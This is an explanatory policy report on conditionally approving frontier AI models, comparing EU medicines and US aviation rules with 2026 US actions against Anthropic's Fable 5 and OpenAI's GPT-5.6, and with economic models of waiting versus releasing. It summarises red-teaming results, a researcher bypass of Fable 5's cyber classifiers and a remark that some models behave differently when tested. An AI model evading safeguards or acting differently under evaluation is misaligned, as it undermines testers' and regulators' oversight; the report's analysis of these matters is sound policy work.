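# Conditional and provisional approval of frontier AI models

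## What is a conditional approval?

A conditional approval is permission to release a product, and it lasts only while the maker meets stated duties and stays within stated limits. Regulators use it when a product looks valuable or urgent but the evidence about it is incomplete. European medicines law has had a formal version since 2006, and US aviation rules provide for aircraft certificates that expire after a year or two. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and AI companies have debated whether frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, should also need a regulator's permission.

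The evidence about a frontier AI model is rarely complete at release. A developer can test it for weeks, but then millions of people use it in ways that no tester tried. A regulator that can only approve or reject the model must either hold back a useful product or allow its release with the main questions unanswered. With a conditional approval, the regulator can limit the users, the uses or the approval period, or require the developer to finish studies later.

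### Permission first, or penalties afterwards

Conditional approval is a form of approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some industries even develop it, until a regulator has reviewed tests of its safety and approved it. The United States adopted this system for drugs after a disaster, which *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for approving frontier AI models, recounts. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had retrieved the remaining stock. A 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

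The alternative is to let companies release what they like and punish them if it does harm. Most US law that touches AI works this way. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), enforcement after the fact tends to start with a press report, a whistleblower or an outside audit, and often comes too late to repair the damage. Fines can be small enough for a large technology firm to budget for. Review before sale shifts the burden of proof to the company, which earns nothing from the product until it shows that the product is safe.

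That power has drawbacks, because review takes time and large firms can bear its cost more easily than new ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) makes the case for licensing frontier models, but only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

A regulator grants a conditional approval knowing that a piece of the evidence is missing, and makes the permission depend on the company supplying it. The word "conditional" is a little misleading, because an ordinary licence can carry conditions too. EUPATI's *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, a training text for patients, explains that a standard European authorisation for a medicine rests on a full set of data, but that the regulator may still ask for further safety studies. A standard authorisation lasts five years, and after one renewal it normally has no end date.

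A provisional approval is distinguished instead by its end date. It expires on a set day unless the regulator renews it or makes it permanent. In US aviation law, for example, a provisional certificate for a new aircraft type lasts 24 months in one class and 12 months in the other (eCFR, *§ 21.77 Duration*). An approval can be both conditional and provisional, as in the European scheme for medicines.

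European law also has a separate category, approval in exceptional circumstances, for medicines on which full data will normally never exist. Regulators do not expect these approvals to become ordinary ones. The distinction matters for AI because a conditional approval makes sense only if some feasible study could fill the gap in the evidence. If nobody can say what finding would settle whether a model is safe enough, the conditions are permanent terms on which society accepts the uncertainty.

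### The five parts

Any approval of this kind has to settle five things: the evidence required at the start, the limits on use or users, the duties owed afterwards, the clock, and the way out. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) deals with almost all of this in four pages, and it is a good text to learn from. (The US has its own route for early access to drugs, accelerated approval.)

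To receive conditional approval, a medicine must meet an unmet medical need, and its benefits must outweigh its risks on the data available. The company must be likely to deliver the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine now must outweigh the risk of knowing less than usual. Except in public health emergencies, the laboratory and manufacturing data must be complete, and only the clinical data, meaning the results from patients, may have gaps. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016) explains that a gap in one part of the file generally requires the company to keep uncertainty in the other parts to a minimum. For example, a company might have shown that tumours respond to a cancer drug but still have to provide the survival data. Tumour response then serves as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is quick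 to obtain and is meant to predict the outcome that matters.

The limits come partly from the route, which is open only to medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, for emergencies and for rare conditions. Companies must also tell patients in the package leaflet that the approval is conditional.

The company must complete or start the studies that will confirm or overturn the early judgment. The approval names each study with its deadline, and the agency publishes the list. Safety reports are due at least every six months. Under the guideline, the company must also explain in advance why the study is feasible, since patients may be unwilling to join a trial of a drug they can already get from a doctor. If the agency does not expect timely results, it may advise against approval.

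The approval lasts one year and can be renewed. Six months before it expires, the company applies for renewal and reports on its progress, and the agency's committee has 90 days to give an opinion. If the company applies in time, the approval stays valid until the Commission decides, because the Commission did not want medicines to leave the market for any reason other than public health. A missed study therefore does not automatically take the product off the market.

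A conditional approval normally ends when it is converted into an ordinary authorisation. The committee can recommend this at any time once the company has met its obligations, and under the regulation a conditional authorisation is not meant to last indefinitely. The regulator can also suspend the approval, which halts it temporarily while somebody examines or fixes a problem, or revoke it, which ends it permanently. The European scheme relies on general medicines law for suspension and revocation.

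### What an AI regulator would be approving

AI models are harder to license than pills, which stay the same after approval, because of how developers build and distribute the models.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. The weights are in effect one computer file, and whoever holds that file has the model without paying to train it. Many developers keep the file on computers they control and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects it to other companies' software. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer of such a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it and for what. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with enough computing power can then run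 the model, alter it and pass it on, and nobody can recall it.

Four of the five parts depend on control that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A regulator can demand evidence before the weights are published. Afterward, it can still press hosting sites and cloud companies to drop the model, but it can't control copies on private machines, so usage limits, deadlines and revocation become much less effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Conditions on a closed model may therefore keep a dangerous ability scarce for months, but not much longer.

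Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones) and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. They use several layers because each one fails sometimes. In tests summarised by the *International AI Safety Report*, skilled attackers who had ten attempts still got through about half the time. For a closed model, approval needs to cover both the weights and the safeguards. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers and account monitoring.

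Models also change after release. Developers adjust a deployed model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, often to fix a weakness. A model can also become more capable while its weights stay the same, because engineers write better software around it that lets it plan, retry or use tools. An approval has to specify which changes the developer may make freely and which require new tests.

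Those tests, usually called evaluations, take several forms. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scores. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to draw out harmful behaviour. Serious testers also use elicitation, applying the best available prompts, tools and extra training to see the most a model can do. A failed attempt proves little, since a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Some models also now behave differently when they are being tested, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that this makes pre-release results less reliable. The AI Now Institute also complained that companies choose the measures for red teaming themselves, and that red teaming looks for weaknesses but does not test whether the product works.

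In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model called Kestrel that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders want to use it immediately, and criminals would too. The company's safeguards work well in laboratory tests, but nobody knows how well they will work when thousands of determined people try to get around them over many months. The regulator approves Kestrel with that one question unresolved.

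| Part | Terms of the Kestrel approval |
|---|---|
| Evidence at the start | Full capability tests, a security inspection of the developer and laboratory tests of the safeguards. Still missing: the safeguards' record in real use |
| Limits | Access through the developer's own computers only. For three months, 300 vetted organisations; then the public, with the attack-related functions switched off |
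| Duties afterwards | A report on every serious bypass within three days; notice of each update, with a repeat of selected tests; a study of real misuse attempts, due in month nine |
| Clock | Expiry after twelve months, with a renewal application due in month ten |
| Way out | An ordinary licence if the study meets a threshold set in advance; suspension during repairs; revocation if repairs fail |

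The regulator has placed a hold point between the vetted organisations and the public, so general access cannot begin until it has reviewed and accepted the results of the first three months. Suppose it accepts them, and in month five an outside researcher finds a wording that gets past the classifier. The developer reports this within three days. The regulator suspends public access, leaves the vetted organisations connected, and lifts the suspension when the developer has retrained the classifier and passed the tests again. If the study is unfinished at month twelve, the approval lapses and the developer has to make the case for continuing. Without the end date, the regulator would have to make the case for stopping, against a company with paying customers and no particular reason to finish the study quickly. If the company had published Kestrel's weights on the first day, suspending public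 access in month five would have achieved very little.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The comparison with drugs entered mainstream AI policy in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues described a deployment licence that a developer would get and keep by showing that it met a set of safety standards. They also warned that the standards and tests for such a scheme were still immature.

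The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (December 2023) draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and bases its proposals on the FDA's treatment of the riskiest medical devices. It calls for an approval gate before a model reaches the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. After approval, companies would disclose incidents and near misses, and the law would compel developers and hosting sites to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful. None of the sixteen recommendations sets an expiry date for approval.

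*Certified Safe*, from August 2024, is the most detailed of these plans. It is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. An imagined Federal AI Administration would oversee every model whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, with gates from the first design to release. The final gate would yield a "model deployment card" listing the legal uses, and any other deployment would be illegal. Afterwards, the regulator and the developer would repeat the capability tests with the newest elicitation methods, and the developer would report incidents. Inspectors could visit and then fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate.

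Of the five parts, this scheme is strong on evidence, limits and duties, and it has a way out, but it has no time limit. *Certified Safe* argues that certificates need no regular renewal because the frontier moves so quickly, presumably assuming that a newer model will soon replace the old one. But people keep using old models, and aviation law, on which the plan draws heavily, has a certificate that expires. *Certified Safe* also expects the developer to prove safety in full before release. This makes the scheme an ordinary licence with close supervision, which offers little to a regulator who must decide before the evidence is complete.

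The AI Now Institute, writing the same month, took no position on whether the US should create a new agency. It doubted that drug-style review suits general-purpose models, since nobody can list in advance everything people will do with them, and thought the method fitted particular applications better. It also found, more relevantly for conditional approval, that the FDA's power peaks just before a drug enters the market, when the company needs its approval, and drops sharply afterwards. For AI products already in use, the institute recommended active monitoring, continuing audits, compulsory documentation and heavy penalties.

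If that is right, a conditional approval postpones the hardest question, whether the early evidence was sound, until the regulator is weakest. An expiry date is one way to restore some of the regulator's leverage, because the company has to reapply.

By mid-2024, the AI Now Institute thought mandatory review before release was a distant prospect. The idea returned in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". But the executive order of June 2 disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out, and sets up a voluntary review instead.

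## What conditions have governments and developers already placed on frontier models?

Developers set the first conditions themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into a page of plausible prose, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent computer science graduates had already put their own replica online in August.

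OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, so it could delay the next stage of the release but could not undo the previous one. It alone chose the stages and judged the evidence.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws, but did not release it to the public. The organisations received access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* puts their number at about 150.

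The announcement alarmed officials in Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded there was "some truth to it", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

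### The executive order of June 2

The government's first formal response was *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. Participating developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. Officials and the developer then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry pushed for 14.

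Under the order, the 30-day period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait well over a month before selling to the public.

The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new AI models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves any authority agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports.

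The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, if officials define the covered models narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. There was a simpler gap in June because the next powerful model came out a week after the order, while the agencies had until August 1 to write the framework.

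### How a rule about foreigners shut down a model for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, with classifiers to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. It calls this buffer a safety margin and made it larger than at any earlier launch.

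Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, before the directive, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The company expected that somebody would eventually find one, and had begun keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

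On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, so the restriction also covered foreign customers in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

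A limit on who may use a model can be only as narrow as the developer's means of telling users apart. If Anthropic had already verified its customers, most Americans would have kept access under the same letter. Because it had not, a rule about foreigners had the effect of a worldwide recall of a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The administration's reasons came out later, in pieces. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told the government. Officials feared that hostile users would do the same and gain access to the capabilities the safeguards blocked. They also said Anthropic had not responded seriously to the concern. *Anthropic's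 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, gave the fullest official defence of the decision when he testified before a House committee in July. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the expertise for such assessments was in another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, because none had to.

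Anthropic acknowledged the bypass but disputed that it gave attackers anything new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published after the episode, reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. The company had warned on June 12 that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

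This account comes from Anthropic, which has a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published an assessment to compare it with. Outside experts tended to side with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

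### Did Commerce have the power?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the export bureau tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls using such a letter for AI models, and for mere access to them, unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, finds several weak points in the legal case. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a set list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That statute fits better but still requires an export, which for a foreigner inside the US means a "release" of the technology. The export bureau explained in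 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers do reveal something, because a rival can collect a huge number of them and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The essay's counterexample is ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not a release, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

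### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove says the list covers more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which is based on the letter, found no explanation of how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

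Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. The delay makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted classifiers on a model open to everyone.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day after more than two weeks offline. No statute required anyone to approve the model, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

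Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. The company also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI, which is part of Commerce, thought highly of safeguards that Commerce's export bureau had found inadequate. The government has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

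Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, on top of a safety margin that users had already complained about, but it gave no figure. The 99% measures only how well the classifier stops one technique, so without a matching number for wrongly blocked work, it is hard to tell whether the condition was worth imposing. CyberScoop expects the change to make Fable even less useful for defending computer systems, which was one of the reasons for releasing such a model.

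Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give government testers expanded early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government, and to share the new safeguards for independent tests
- to set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing
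- to work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation

These commitments are more useful than the classifier in the long run, since they would apply to the next model too. But Anthropic made them in a blog post, with no deadlines and no stated penalty for breaking them.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gives an attacker more than existing tools do, works across many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack or is easy to find. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. Commerce and Anthropic had no such scale on June 12. A conditional approval would need to include one in its terms from the start, so that both sides know what kind of failure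 leads to a suspension.

### GPT-5.6: approval customer by customer

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began a limited preview instead on June 26, the day Mythos 5 came back. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". AsiaOne put the number of approved customers at roughly 20.

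OpenAI judged that the model did not reach Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release, and says the company would use the preview to test whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to it as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers and cyber defenders, among others.

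On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and Quartz (2026) dates the start of the public rollout to July 9. The preview had lasted 13 days. It resembled a hold point, except that neither OpenAI nor the government has published any results the model was required to show. Outsiders cannot tell whether the preview revealed anything or whether the clearance depended on what it revealed.

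### The framework nobody may read

The agencies finished their framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed a group of companies on the final version at the White House on August 4 and do not plan to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework excludes open-weight models. During the review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and logs who uses it. A mix of officials conducts the review, and no single agency is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models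 that are nearly ready for launch.

The rule about employees is unusual. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that earlier proposals often overlooked a developer's own use of an unreleased model. The exclusion of open models has a practical basis, since nobody can withdraw published weights. But open models could still be reviewed before publication, and by that reasoning they need such a review more than closed models do.

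The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. On October 30 the government told the group that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records. One is the framework itself, a seven-page file dated July 31. Another 28, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a model. Officials evidently began clearing partners by name the week of the GPT-5.6 preview and continued after the framework was finished.

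OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is the best-documented model reviewed under the framework. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests. It then released the model to a limited set of organisations, followed within days by paying customers, and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

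This time OpenAI had no complaints about the government's review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes Altman calling it a "productive process". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters officials had asked for no changes. That could mean that the safeguards were good or that the review was light, and the public has no findings from which to judge.

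Anthropic now follows a similar pattern. When it upgraded its models on November 9, it offered Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Staged access began in April as an emergency measure and now looks like a permanent market division between the general public and vetted professionals.

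### How the episodes score

None of these arrangements called itself a conditional approval. Still, each has some of the five parts that such an approval needs.

| Episode | Evidence at the start | Limits | Duties afterwards | Clock | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's own judgment | Smaller versions first | None to any outside body | No fixed dates | Full release; recall impossible |
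| Mythos Preview, April | Mainly Anthropic's own tests | About 150 organisations | Set by Anthropic | None known | Anthropic's decision |
| Mythos 5, June 26 | Commerce's finding that safeguards were adequate | Organisations on a government list | A promise to work on protocols and standards | None | Lutnick could change the list at any time |
| Fable 5, June 30 | Government tests of old and new safeguards, unpublished | A stricter classifier | Four voluntary commitments | None | No stated procedure; a new letter remained possible |
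| GPT-5.6, June 26 | Federal evaluation, unpublished | About 20 customers | Further testing during the preview | None announced; 13 days in practice | Clearance by officials, criteria unknown |
| August framework | Classified benchmark and up to 30 days of access | Trusted partners first | Unknown | 30 days for the review, none known for the approval | Unknown |

Every episode involved limits, and most of these restricted who could use the model, since a developer that runs its own model can impose such a restriction within hours. The June 26 letter on Mythos 5 comes closest to a conditional approval because it rests on a finding about safeguards, names the permitted users and states that the permission can change.

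The time limits are the weakest part. The order's only limit on the review of a model is the 30 days, which binds the government. This is a sensible protection for developers because it stops officials from holding a model indefinitely, but there is no known deadline for revisiting the decision after release. None of the published terms required a study after release to check whether the early judgment was right. The European rules for medicines require both a date for revisiting the decision and a follow-up study for a conditional approval.

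### Secret licensing or a necessary response?

Critics call the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government showed every developer what happens to those who refuse when it imposed an export ban on one company and, two weeks later, made a "request" to its main rival. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing when asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, answering that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order.

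Congress never voted for such a system, and the rules are secret, so a company cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to the best models before an election and leaves the other out, or that holds back a company's model while a rival in which the president's family has invested releases its own. The public might never learn of either under the present arrangements. The worry extends beyond the left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden, and Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush, called the approach chaotic and unpredictable.

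The Commerce Department cited statutes, so the complaint that it acted with no legal authority is too strong, but it is less clear whether those statutes cover a chatbot. Some secrecy is also reasonable. A published benchmark would show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most, and the government says the partner lists derive from companies' confidential customer lists. It claims that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the benchmark, but less so for a document that sets out who reviews a model, for how long and with what right of reply. The European Medicines Agency publishes the conditions on each medicine without revealing trade secrets.

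The public record shows an opportunity for favouritism but no proven case. Anthropic got the harsher treatment, and it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the two companies' situations also differed in June. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and agreed to wait, while Anthropic's model was already on sale and the company had reportedly declined to withdraw it. Either the dispute or these differences could explain the harsher treatment, and written reasons from an agency would have made it possible to tell which did.

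The case for the government starts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Within three days of launch, a report arrived that someone had bypassed those safeguards, and officials could not know how much further the next person would get. A model available to hundreds of millions of people may do damage before a normal rulemaking can begin. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and ended with a better classifier and closer cooperation. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

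Anthropic replies that the bypass reached only abilities already on the market, and that no safeguard in the industry could meet a rule against all bypasses. An official could fairly respond that an early breach suggests weak defences even if it exposes nothing valuable. But that argument better supports an urgent investigation, perhaps with temporary limits on the cyber functions, than a worldwide shutdown without stated reasons. The government had also helped test the same safeguards before launch, and nothing on record shows that it asked for a delay. On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about procedure. Whether the danger was serious remains unsettled, because the people who say it was have not shown their assessment.

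Smaller developers have a separate complaint, because officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants it published. Makers of open-weight models do not face the review, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that the government appears to endorse. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

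The two camps disagree less about the remedy than their language suggests. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would also consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Several bills in Congress would create powers of this kind. Kessler was less supportive at the July hearing, telling the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

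## When is it better to approve early with conditions than to wait?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to act early and when to wait for better evidence, at first in decisions about forests and oil fields and more recently about AI. Their advice ranges from waiting decades to releasing immediately. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how easily society can reverse a mistake and whether anyone can learn about the danger without using the technology.

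### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed development that nobody can undo, such as clearing an old forest. A planner who waits can still clear the forest next year, and may know by then what it is worth.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example of a planner deciding whether to clear a forest or preserve it. Clearing the forest today is worth 200. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Waiting one period and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. A planner who must decide now compares 200 with 190, the average of 320 and 60, and clears the forest. But a planner who can wait for the answer will preserve the forest if it is valuable and clear it if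 it is not, which is worth 230 on average. The difference of 40 between 230 and 190 is the quasi-option value, the amount that better information adds when the planner has kept the decision open.

Acting now is sometimes better than waiting, even when the action is irreversible. If clearing the forest today were worth 250, the planner should do it. Waiting also has no benefit if nobody will know more next year.

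Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this independent learning and contrasted it with dependent learning, where the development itself produces the information. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company has to drill a few wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. If only development can supply the information, the case for some development gets stronger, though how much stronger depends on how much development is needed.

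A frontier AI model involves both kinds of learning. Laboratory tests and red teaming, like the biologists' work, need no release. Learning how well the safeguards hold up against thousands of determined users is more like exploring the oil field. It may require a limited release, which serves the same purpose as the exploratory well.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator facing a firm with its own interests, unlike the forest example, where a single owner cares about everybody. The firm's product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, the firm pays for tests, and each noisy result raises or lowers everyone's shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, but a bad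 product harms society every month it stays on sale. Withdrawing the product costs nothing and is final.

A planner who cared only about society would use three cut-offs. The planner would abandon the product if the estimate fell to the lowest cut-off and release it if the estimate rose to the highest. After release, the planner would withdraw the product if the estimate fell to the middle cut-off.

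The firm earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release at once and never withdraw. Some of the benefit of a good product also goes to people other than the firm. The size of this outside benefit largely determines which legal tool works best.

| Tool | What the regulator sets | What the firm still decides | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A charge for as long as a bad product is on sale | Testing, release and withdrawal | Ideal if there is no outside benefit; otherwise, charging for the full harm makes firms give up too early |
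| Withdrawal power | The estimate at which the product must go | Testing and release | Firms persist longer with testing than under liability with the same exit point, and release earlier if testing is cheap |
| Authorisation | The bars for both release and withdrawal | How long to keep testing | Beats liability once the outside benefit is large enough |

Henry and colleagues suggest that a regulator who can set a bar for release, set a bar for withdrawal and impose liability should combine these tools according to the size of the outside benefit. If the benefit is small, the regulator should set both bars exactly where the planner would and use liability to stop firms from testing poor products for too long. If it is large, the regulator should drop liability and lower both bars, because firms would otherwise abandon products that society wants.

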